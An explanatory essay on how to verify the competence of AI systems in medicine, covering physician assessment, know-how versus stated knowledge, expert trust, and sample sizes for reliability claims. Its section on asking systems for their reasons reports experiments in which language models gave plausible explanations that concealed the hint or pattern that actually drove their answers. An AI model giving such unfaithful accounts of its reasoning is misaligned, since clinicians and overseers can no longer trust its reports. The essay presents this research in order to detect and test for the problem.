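# How to verify the competence of AI systems in medicine and other expert fields

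## What verifying competence means, and how it is done for doctors

Verifying an AI system's competence means gathering evidence that it does a given kind of expert work reliably. This matters in any field where people take expert advice, and especially in medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone. Hospitals, regulators and patients now have to decide whether to rely on systems that answer clinical questions in fluent prose. Most of these systems use a large language model (LLM), which *Artificial Authority* describes as an AI system that learns statistical patterns from very large collections of text and writes by estimating which words are likely to come next. Medicine has decades of research on how to test its practitioners, and much of it applies to testing AI systems.

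Lay readers cannot reliably judge the accuracy of medical answers by reading them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from an online health platform, had a language model answer them, and asked four physicians to grade the answers. The physicians' grades put 44% of the answers in the low-accuracy group. Lay readers rated those answers about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors, and they did no better than chance at guessing whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer. Current models are much more accurate than the one tested, but the finding is mostly about readers, who have not become better at judging answers.

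*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology. They answered questions alone and then again after seeing the answer of CORA, an LLM-based system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but some physicians who had started out right switched to a wrong answer from CORA. When CORA was wrong, these initially correct physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and the study did not assign the persuasive citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the difference.

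Studies conflict on whether a system's stated confidence is a good guide to its correctness. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found that confidence tended to be higher when answers were wrong. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that confidence separated right from wrong answers well, scoring about 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the sample included few wrong answers. A hospital would need to test its own system on many cases to learn which pattern it follows. Asking the system to explain its answers may not help either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was correct.

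### A right answer and a reliable performer

Competence is the reliable performance of a defined range of tasks under the conditions in which they will be done. Medical educators often define it more broadly. *Defining and Assessing Professional Competence* (Epstein and Hundert, 2002) describes it as "the habitual and judicious use" of knowledge, technical skill, reasoning, communication, emotions, values and reflection in daily practice. The paper's most important points for this report are that competence is habitual and that it depends on context. To illustrate the role of context, the paper compares two 52-year-old women with similar chest pain. One is a well-insured executive in an emergency department, and the other is a homeless, uninsured woman who occasionally visits an inner-city clinic. Caring for the second woman takes different skills, which a doctor who treats the first well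 may not have.

One correct answer is weak evidence of competence. A system that is right 70% of the time has a 70% chance of getting any given question right, and when it does, that answer can't distinguish it from a system that is always right. Research on doctors gives little reason to trust a single answer more because the case was hard. *The assessment of professional competence* (Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010) sums up the research as "one measure is no measure". It reviews studies in which candidates worked through elaborate written cases, and performance on one case was a poor predictor of performance on the next, even within the same field of medicine. Researchers later found the same thing with practically every form of test.

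An LLM can give different outputs each time it is run on the same input, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. Evaluators therefore have to test its reliability over repeated attempts at the same case as well as across different cases.

### What the system is, and whom it advises

An LLM-based medical system usually combines a model with written instructions, a document search, software that lets it carry out a series of steps, and perhaps access to patient records. All of these affect performance. When Chanda and colleagues added CORA's search to five different models, the weakest gained 8.6 percentage points on multiple-choice dermatology questions and the strongest gained 0.3. So testing the model alone doesn't show how well the product a hospital buys performs.

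What needs verifying also depends on the system's role. CORA advises a clinician, who can overrule it, so their combined performance is what matters. How much a chatbot helps a patient depends on what the patient thinks to mention and does with the reply. When a system acts alone, for example by issuing a prescription that no doctor reviews, nobody is there to catch its mistakes.

*Governing generative AI* (Falk, 2026) instead distinguishes systems that complement clinical judgment from systems that substitute for it, and counts information tools for patients as complements because a human remains accountable. That distinction may work for assigning liability, but it works less well for testing, since Shekar's lay readers lacked the expertise to catch the errors they were shown.

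### How medicine certifies doctors

Written examinations come first, and until the 1950s and 1960s these were mostly essays. According to Newble (2004), in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, medical schools gave essays up because examiners marked them inconsistently and they covered too little of the subject in the time available. Multiple-choice papers fixed both problems, and their scores have some relation to later practice. Epstein and Hundert report that doctors with higher scores on Canadian licensing examinations, which combine multiple-choice papers with tests on simulated patients, later prescribed more appropriately and did more breast-cancer screening. They also report that board-certified family physicians in Florida were nearly twice as likely to be sued as uncertified ones, which at least shows that the link between certification and outcomes is inconsistent.

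Most medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which dates from the 1970s, to test what candidates do with a patient in front of them. Candidates rotate through stations, typically spending five to ten minutes at each. At each station they perform one set task, such as taking a history or examining a chest, while an examiner fills in a structured marking sheet. The patient is often a standardised patient, an actor trained to present the same illness in the same way to every candidate. Such actors are convincing enough that when they visited doctors' practices unannounced, the doctors detected fewer than one in ten, according to Epstein and Hundert.

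To design an OSCE, examiners draw a grid with skills along one side and medical conditions along the other, then choose stations that cover it. Newble describes a way to set the pass mark for each station. Examiners score each candidate on a score sheet and separately judge the performance as a pass, a fail or borderline. The pass mark is the average score of the borderline candidates.

The OSCE's designers thought that disagreement between examiners was the main flaw in clinical examinations. Standard tasks and checklists reduced it, but variation from case to case proved a much larger source of error. Newble estimates that an OSCE used alone needs to last four to eight hours, which few schools can manage. At one school, a 90-minute OSCE had a reliability of about 0.6, where 1 means perfectly reproducible scores. Adding a 90-minute written paper raised the combined reliability to an acceptable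 0.8.

Checklists tend to reward whatever is easy to write down. When van der Vleuten and colleagues' school introduced OSCEs, students promptly began memorising the checklists.

After medical school, doctors enter residency, several years of paid work under supervision. Much of their assessment consists of small daily decisions about how closely to supervise them. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior student about to take a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor can sit in, or can wait outside and judge from the student's account afterwards. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the supervisor might well choose differently.

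Entrustment turns such decisions into a formal procedure: it is the decision to let a trainee do a particular task with less supervision. Ten Cate and Taylor (2020), in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, set out five levels for each task:

1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does it with a supervisor close at hand.
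4. The trainee does it unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises others.

The decision should draw on several sources of evidence, and the amount needed varies by task. For colonoscopy, one rule required 140 supervised procedures before independence, but in one study trainees did not all reach a 90% success rate until they had done 500. Ten Cate and Taylor also suggest that supervisors ask the trainee, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?" They want each entrustment to lapse if the doctor stops practising the task.

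Time in training cannot replace these judgments. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,987 paediatric residents in 23 programmes. By the end of training, the share of residents judged ready to work unsupervised reached 90% for only 8 of 17 core activities. It was 58% for common behavioural and mental health problems. These figures reflect committees' opinions rather than patient outcomes, but the committees had watched the residents work.

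Doctors are still reviewed after they qualify, but more loosely. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, sorts the methods by whether they measure patients' outcomes, the care given, or the number of procedures done. One outcome measure, the death rate among a cardiologist's heart attack patients, also depends on the rest of the team and how sick the patients were, and estimating it takes many patients. Checking whether the doctor ordered the right tests avoids some of these problems but doesn't show whether the patients got better. Ratings also help, and those from about ten colleagues or 25 patients are enough for a stable estimate of some qualities.

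### Miller's four levels

The usual way to classify all these methods is a pyramid that the psychologist George Miller proposed in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990). Its four levels are knows, knows how, shows how and does. Each level can be applied to a task such as taking a history from a patient with chest pain.

- **Knows:** the student can list the features that distinguish angina from other causes of chest pain.
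- **Knows how:** given a written case, the student can say what to ask next and what each reply would suggest.
- **Shows how:** the student takes the history from an actor at an OSCE station, with an examiner watching.
- **Does:** the doctor takes such histories from whoever comes through the door on an ordinary night shift, tired, with other patients waiting.

A candidate can pass at one level and fail at the next. Norcini uses the word "competence" for the second level alone, which is much narrower than the definition above. The pyramid's top level rests on the idea that observing real practice is a better guide to routine performance than a test, an idea he concedes is "sensible but still unproved".

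In his view, observation at that level has to be routine or covert, or it becomes another examination. *Changes in nurses' knowledge and observed clinical practice* used a written test for the two lowest levels, a demonstration for the third, and direct observation of routine care for the top. But if a nurse notices the observer with the checklist, the observation may test only the third level, "shows how".

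*Entrustment Decision Making* (Ten Cate, Carraccio and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding a fifth level, "trusted", above "does", because letting a trainee work alone means trusting them beyond what anyone has observed. The supervisor judges that the trainee will cope with situations that have not come up yet, and accepts the risk of being wrong.

### Where an AI system differs from a trainee

Falk and others want to govern medical AI much as trainees are governed. The comparison is useful, but it fails in at least three ways.

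The most helpful difference is that developers can copy an AI system and test it thousands of times. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 models on a new test of 5,000 items, far more than any medical school could give its students. A tester can also start every case in a fresh session, so that earlier cases do not influence later ones. Testing on so many cases removes much of the sampling problem that makes OSCEs so long, at least for tasks that can be done on a computer and have answers that can be checked. The drawback is that copies share their faults, so a system's blind spot is present in every hospital that has installed it, while a resident's affects only that resident's patients.

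An AI system can also change much faster than a doctor. A doctor who passed an examination in June is about as competent in July, and the skills that ten Cate and Taylor worry about fade over weeks at the fastest, more often over years. A developer can replace a model between one shift and the next, and a change to the instructions or the document search can alter the answers even if the model stays the same. McKinney and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to test a locked version. The result applies only to that version, so the hospital has to check whether that version is still running.

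The third difference is that an AI system's mistakes need not resemble human ones. A supervisor who sees a resident manage a difficult heart failure case will assume that the resident can also read a drug chart. Long experience with people makes that a fair guess, even though doctors perform unevenly from case to case. There is much less evidence to support the same guess about an AI system. McKinney and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can change performance, and Chanda and colleagues' physicians judged that only about 61% of the sources CORA cited supported its answer, a fault that a supervisor would soon correct in a resident. These findings don't show that AI errors are always strange, but testers cannot rely on their sense of which mistakes a capable doctor would never make.

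Miller's levels are still a workable way to sort the evidence, as long as the top level, "does", keeps its meaning of performance in actual practice. Peng and colleagues apply "does" to tasks such as diagnostic conversations and writing discharge summaries, which they test on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No patient's care depends on the result, so in Miller's terms even a perfect score is evidence of "shows how" at most. The same is true of silent running, in which a system works on live cases but the staff giving care never see its output, although this is closer to practice.

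| Miller's level | Evidence about a doctor | Evidence about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Factual questions in written examinations | Benchmark questions with set answers |
| Knows how | Written case scenarios | Open answers to written cases, graded by experts |
| Shows how | OSCE stations with standardised patients | Simulated consultations; tests on real cases, including silent running |
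| Does | Supervised residency, entrustment, later review | Randomised trials in real care, supervised practice, monitoring after release |

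## Why a test of stated knowledge does not establish skill

The two lower levels of Miller's pyramid test what a candidate can state, and the two upper levels test what the candidate does with a patient. Stated knowledge is much easier to test. It matters how closely it predicts good work, because if the link were close, a hospital could settle most questions about an AI system with a long written exam.

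### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction its usual names, "knowing that" and "knowing how", in the 1940s. Knowing that is knowledge of a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy. Someone who can play the piano or make a pie has knowing how, or know-how. Ryle opposed the view that know-how is just knowledge of facts, which he called the "intellectualist legend". On that view, a good surgeon is someone who knows many truths about surgery and applies them.

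Ryle argued that if acting intelligently always required first considering a truth about how to act, the result would be an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs several versions of this argument, his best known. Considering truths is itself something people do well or badly. A doctor may know that low blood pressure often calls for fluids, and that fluids can harm people with heart failure, and then meet a patient who has both problems. Picking the rule that fits this patient takes intelligence. If that required a further truth about which rule to pick, applying the further truth would take intelligence too, and so on, and the doctor would never treat anybody. Since doctors do treat people, Ryle concluded that intelligent action can't always come from considering truths beforehand.

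Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001), the paper that set off the present debate according to Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021). They pointed out that the regress starts only if considering a truth is itself a deliberate act, and often it isn't. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without stopping to think about it. They also argued that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their account, knowing how to swim is knowing about some way of swimming that it is a way for you to swim.

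This condition seems too easy to meet. A swimming instructor can point at someone doing the crawl and tell a beginner that this is a way the beginner could swim too. The beginner may correctly believe this and still drown in deep water. Defenders of the view usually reply that the beginner knows the fact in the wrong way. They say a swimmer knows it under a "practical mode of presentation", which means, roughly, as something to carry out rather than something to watch. Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that it is just know-how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already execute. On Pavese's account, anyone who represents a task in this way is able to do it.

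The disagreement matters less for test design than it seems. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that the swimmer knows a fact in a way that the beginner does not, the two would give the same correct answer on a written paper. To tell them apart, the examiner has to watch them try to swim, and the same is true if Ryle is right.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that skilled people often can't put their skill into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he explained that cyclists stay upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on their speed and lean. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride. He also described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student can't see what the radiologist is talking about, and the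 details in the films start to appear only after weeks of looking and listening.

Other people can sometimes find out what a skilled person can't say. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first had no answer. The researchers then took them through particular incidents and found a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Other nurses now learn these cues in a training programme. The nurses had the skill before they could explain it, so Polanyi's point holds for the performer at a given moment, but the skill can still be explained later.

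### Checking a statement and sampling a skill

A single check can settle whether a statement is right. If a system says the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult is four grams, a pharmacist can look it up, and the answer stays right whoever repeats it, at least until the guidance changes. Skill at taking a patient's history can't be checked this way. An examiner who watches one consultation learns how that one went, but can only infer whether the next will go as well. That inference gets stronger only as the examiner watches more consultations, with patients who vary as real patients do.

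Answering questions correctly is also a skill in this sense, since one right answer is weak evidence that the next will be right. A long written examination is therefore a sample of how well someone answers examination questions, and it is a mistake to treat it as a sample of consultations.

When the whole product of a task is a document, a test can come very close to the work. A language model that writes a discharge summary, for example, is doing the job itself. Most clinical work differs more from a test. A written case usually gives the relevant facts already sorted, while in a consultation someone has to find out that the patient stopped taking the tablets in March. A system that can correctly describe in writing how to take a history may still fail to ask whether the patient is still taking the tablets.

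### What practitioners say and what they do

Health researchers have measured the gap between knowledge and practice in human doctors, often in India. Das and Hammer (2005), in *Money for Nothing*, tested a sample of doctors in Delhi with vignettes, hypothetical cases that a doctor talks through in an interview. A month later, they observed the same doctors in their practices. The doctors did less than they knew they should. Those who knew more also did more, so the vignettes provided some information about practice. But under-qualified private-sector doctors gave better care on average than better-qualified public-sector doctors, despite knowing less, so hiring on vignette scores alone would have favored the group that gave worse care.

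Doctors may behave better when they know someone is watching. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, avoided this problem by using standardised patients, actors who came unannounced. They studied 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, 80% of whom had no medical degree. Every practitioner completed two vignettes, one about diarrhoea and one about severe pneumonia. In the diarrhoea vignette, an interviewer described a father seeking treatment for his two-year-old son, who had had loose stools for two days. The interviewer read out scripted replies to the practitioner's questions while a second interviewer noted what the practitioner asked. The practitioners had also agreed to a visit from an actor within two months. For 178 of them, chosen at random, the actor played the same father with the same story. For the other 162, he played a father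 whose child had signs of severe pneumonia. The actors came without a child, as is common in India when a relative seeks treatment.

The main treatment for the child with diarrhoea is oral rehydration salts, which are cheap and easy to get.

| Diarrhoea case | In the vignette | With the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Asked how often the child passed stools | 46.2% | 29.8% |
| Offered rehydration salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
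| Gave potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Gave fully correct treatment | 3.5% | 0% |

The pneumonia case showed only a small gap between knowledge and practice. In the vignette, 11.8% of practitioners chose a treatment without antibiotics, and 14.8% did so with the actor. But the practitioners' knowledge was so poor that their practice had little room to be worse. Only 8.8% named the correct drugs in the vignette. A system whose practice matches its stated knowledge could therefore still be bad at both.

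Most of these practitioners had no medical training, but studies of tuberculosis suggest that lack of training does not fully explain the gap. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes comparisons in which an actor with a textbook case, two to three weeks of cough and fever, visited providers before a survey team gave them a vignette of the same patient, so the vignette can't have warned them about the actor. According to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, use of a chest X-ray or sputum test was higher in the vignettes than with the actors, by 62 percentage points in Delhi and 47 in China. The Delhi comparison covered only 69 providers, but the difference is so large that the small sample hardly matters.

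These results don't show that the practitioners lacked know-how in Ryle's sense, since nearly all of them could surely have handed over a packet of salts. Kwan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to effort and incentives. In one Indian study, the same doctors were more likely to manage the same case correctly in their private clinics than in their public posts. In Mumbai, care was worse in the evening than in the morning. In a Chinese study, actors posed as patients with a viral sore throat, which antibiotics can't treat. Doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 85% of visits when they stood to profit from it and in 14% when the actor planned to buy any medicine elsewhere.

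Financial incentives explain less in other cases. *What drives poor quality of care for child diarrhea* (Wagner, 2024) used randomised experiments in India to estimate that providers' belief that patients don't want rehydration salts explained 42% of the failure to prescribe them, while financial incentives explained only 5%.

AI systems don't get tired in the evening or take a share of the pharmacy's profits, so these studies don't show how large the gap would be for them. The vignettes missed the problem because they left out the pressures that changed what the practitioners did. A chatbot can face some of the same pressures, such as a patient who keeps asking for antibiotics, and a test that leaves them out will also miss their effect. Testers can copy the researchers' method and present the same illness twice, once with the patient insisting on antibiotics and once without.

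### When to trust a skill that nobody can explain

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment is often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert needs enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. The nurses met both conditions. Long-term political forecasters don't, and a large study by Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. In either case, the expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is reliable.

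Reading scans mostly meets the condition of regularity. A fracture changes the image in ways that recur from patient to patient, and the image is static while the reader studies it. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found genuine expertise among photo interpreters and listed static material as a favourable condition. Feedback is less reliable. A radiologist who reports a suspicious shadow may hear what the biopsy found, but one who passes a film as normal may never hear about the cancer that another hospital found a year later. An AI developer can get better feedback by training and testing the system on scans linked to biopsies and later follow-up. If the developer treats radiologists' reports as the right answers, the system can learn to repeat their misses, and a test marked against the same kind of reports won't reveal it.

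Long-term prognosis is much harder. How long a 60-year-old with early kidney disease will live depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. The doctor who makes the estimate learns whether it was right years later, if at all, and by then treatment has changed. The feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was infecting them. Similarly, if doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, the death appears to prove them right.

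Skill at prognosis is still possible. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because skill improves the odds without guaranteeing any one hand, and survival among large groups of patients is similarly regular. They also cite Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies, in which simple statistical formulas almost always predicted outcomes better than human judges. An AI system may well be better than doctors at prognosis. But confirming its ten-year forecasts on new patients takes ten years, and the developer will have replaced the system long before then. The alternative is to test it on old records, whose patients received older treatments.

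The two conditions are a fair guide to where verification will be easy, even though they describe how people learn and an AI system learns differently. An AI system still can't find cues that don't exist, and its testers need much the same feedback as a human learner, because they can't mark its answers without known outcomes.

Skill at one task in a field does not establish skill at the others. Physicians and nurses appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, the professions with real expertise and those without it, because they are good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. So an AI system's excellent record at reading chest films is no reason to believe its survival estimates.

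### How a layperson can judge an expert

Most people who rely on a medical system will never test it themselves. Socrates raises their problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from an impostor. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a version where a novice with no reliable opinion of their own must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, does better than the great majority of people, and can use this knowledge to answer new questions. He leaves aside people such as violinists, whose expertise is mainly a skill, though he grants that intellectual expertise involves skill too.

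Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He meant them for human experts, and some apply better than others when the expert is an AI.

Arguments are the least reliable evidence of skill, because a novice usually can't assess the premises and may instead judge by who seems to be winning, for example who answers every objection quickly and smoothly. Quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of a person's skill and close to worthless as evidence of a language model's, since a model can produce them in defence of either side. The lay readers in Shekar's study, who trusted low-accuracy answers about as much as doctors' answers, had little besides smoothness to judge by.

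Goldman worried that a hundred followers who repeat their guru's opinion add no weight to it. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and many products run on the same few models, so three chatbots that agree may be closer to one opinion than to three. David Coady replied to Goldman in *When experts disagree* (2006) that opinions do not always have to be independent to add weight. Even if Coady is right, somebody has to find out how much weight the agreement of these particular systems deserves by checking how often they make the same mistake on the same case, which a patient comparing chatbots at home can't do.

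Credentials are still some evidence of competence. A doctor's licence is informative because it is based on years of observed work as well as examinations. A regulator's or hospital's approval of an AI system is about as informative to a patient as the tests it was based on, and only if it covers the version in use. Evidence of bias is also still relevant. The system has no salary or reputation to protect, but the company that sells it has revenue and a reputation at stake, and whoever paid for the evaluation may too.

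Track records remain the best evidence of skill. In Goldman's example, a novice can't follow the calculation that predicts a solar eclipse, but can look up on the day and see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting this right must know something. Much of medicine allows a similar check, because outcomes such as biopsy results eventually become known. An AI system can also build up a record quickly from past cases whose outcomes are already known. But a record from an earlier version, or from another hospital with different patients, doesn't carry over without some evidence that the difference doesn't matter. The patient also usually has to take someone's word for the record, so the people who compile it need checking too.

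### Asking the system for its reasons

An evaluator could instead ask the system to explain its reasoning, as a supervisor would ask a resident. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether trust in a medical AI requires such explanations.

Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that regulators should require careful tests of a system's accuracy for a defined use, but not an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium in bipolar disorder is still uncertain. They were right to use both because the evidence of benefit was good, whereas many treatments with a convincing rationale turned out not to help. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued similarly in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that people can justifiably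 trust an opaque system if a reliable process produced its results. They count validation, tests of robustness, expert judgment and a history of successful and failed use as evidence of reliability. They add that a trustworthy result doesn't settle what a doctor should do, which also depends on the patient's values.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, partly to decide who could safely stay at home. One model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because the hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home would have killed some of them. The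 most accurate model, a neural network, had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect what it had learned, and the researchers decided against using it on patients.

More accuracy testing on the same records would not have caught this, because the prediction was correct on those records. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards can't match the model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. She also argued that when data come as a table of meaningful measurements, developers can often build a readable model that is just as accurate, and that they should do so.

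The asthma case is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a high accuracy score is enough, but London can answer it. The records measured deaths under the care that patients received, and the hospital wanted to know who would do well without that care. A test of the intended use, such as a trial of the system's advice, could have exposed the error, though the trial might have harmed patients. It is much better to find such a rule first by reading the model, so readable models are worth having where they exist, because testers can see from them where to look. They exist for risk scores, but nobody has yet built one that can hold an open conversation with a patient. For systems that do hold such conversations, the only readable explanation is usually the one the system writes itself.

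Experiments give good grounds for doubting the explanations that models give for their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering, adding a hint about the answer to each question. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old and the rates will differ for current ones, so a hospital can't assume either that the problem has gone or that it is still this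 bad.

People have a milder form of the same fault. Kahneman and Klein warn researchers not to expect decision-makers to explain their decisions accurately. In the diarrhoea vignette, 12.6% of Mohanan's practitioners denied prescribing antibiotics when they had just prescribed them, perhaps because some didn't know which of their drugs were antibiotics. A supervisor who questions a resident can at least draw on years of shared training to judge the reply.

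A tester can check the reason an AI system gives for a recommendation by changing the fact it cites. If the system recommends stopping a drug and gives the patient's high potassium as the reason, the tester can rerun the case with normal potassium and everything else the same. If the system still recommends stopping the drug over repeated runs, the high potassium was probably not the actual reason.

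## How many observed cases a claim of reliability needs

Testers can check only a sample of a system's work, and the number of cases they check limits how reliable they can claim it is. Suppose a hospital checks an AI system's advice on 100 patients and finds no mistakes. A system that makes mistakes on 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of achieving the same result, so the result is only weak evidence that the system's error rate is below 1%.

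### What a clean record rules out

Call the system's long-run failure rate p. Its chance of succeeding on one case is 1 − p, and if cases are independent, its chance of succeeding on n cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

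p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system handles n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is very close to 3/n when n is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. If the system fails once, the limit is based on the chance of seeing at most one failure, and it rises to about 4.7/n.

| Cases observed | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
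|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

A developer who wants to claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 if there is one failure.

Surgeons have made the mistake that this rule guards against. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) examined published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series had recorded an injury to a major blood vessel that caused a patient to lose a limb or die. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series, so the smallest series could not rule out a risk high enough to have ended the practice.

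The limit is a pessimistic figure, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when several such limits are combined, for example to estimate the risk of a procedure with many steps. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) objects more broadly that the rule ignores everything known before the test, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". In this Bayesian approach, the analyst states what earlier evidence suggests about the failure rate and updates it with the new cases. Ignoring 5,000 cases without a failure from a system's previous version does seem wasteful, but somebody has to decide how much of that record applies to the new version, and the developer has an interest in a generous answer. A regulator can reasonably ask for two figures, one from the new cases alone and one that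 includes the earlier evidence.

Observation can't confirm very low failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming it by the rule of three would take three billion flight hours without such an error. Engineers support such figures partly by analysing how each component can fail, but nobody has a comparable analysis of a large language model.

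### Why repeated runs are no substitute for cases

Since a language model's answers vary from run to run, a tester might run 100 cases ten times each and report 1,000 results. How much evidence of reliability these results provide depends on why the system fails.

Two systems can each be right 95% of the time but fail in different ways. The first has a 5% chance of failing on each run, regardless of the case or the results of other runs. The second always fails on the same 5% of cases and always succeeds on the rest. With one run per case, both are expected to score 95%, so their scores can't distinguish them. With eight runs per case, the first is expected to get all eight right on about 66% of cases (0.95^8), and the second on 95%.

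The system with blind spots looks better on this measure, but its errors are harder to fix. A hospital could run the system with random errors three times and take the majority answer, which would raise its accuracy above 99%. The system with blind spots would give the same wrong answer all three times on the cases it gets wrong.

Pass^k is the share of tasks on which a system succeeds in all k attempts. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) traces the measure to τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps using software tools. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks labelled go, divert or stop. On the divert tasks, 11 of 13 agents never succeeded in all three attempts at any task, and the best agent did so on 11% of the tasks. The failures mostly recurred from one attempt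 to the next, as expected when agents have blind spots. On the stop tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either in all three attempts or in none.

The same distinction appears in the formula for how far a system's average score is likely to be from its true average. If every case gets the same number of runs, the variance of the mean score is

σ²(case)/n(cases) + σ²(run)/(n(cases) × n(runs))

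Here σ²(case) measures how much the system's true success rate varies from case to case, and σ²(run) measures how much its results vary between runs of the same case. Rerunning the same cases, however many times, shrinks only the second term, because the tester still learns nothing about other cases.

For the system with blind spots, σ²(run) is zero. Testing it on 100 cases gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, whether the tester runs each case once or a thousand times. With 1,000 different cases, it falls to 0.7 points. The random system has no variation between cases, so 100 cases with ten runs each are as good as 1,000 cases with one run. Since testers don't know in advance which kind of system they have, testing new cases is safer than repeating old ones. Ten failure-free runs on each of 100 cases don't justify the 0.3% limit in the table, because the limit is still 3%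 if failures depend only on the case.

Most systems fall between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with running each question once, running it twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, four times by half, and six times by five-ninths. No number of runs cuts it by more than two-thirds.

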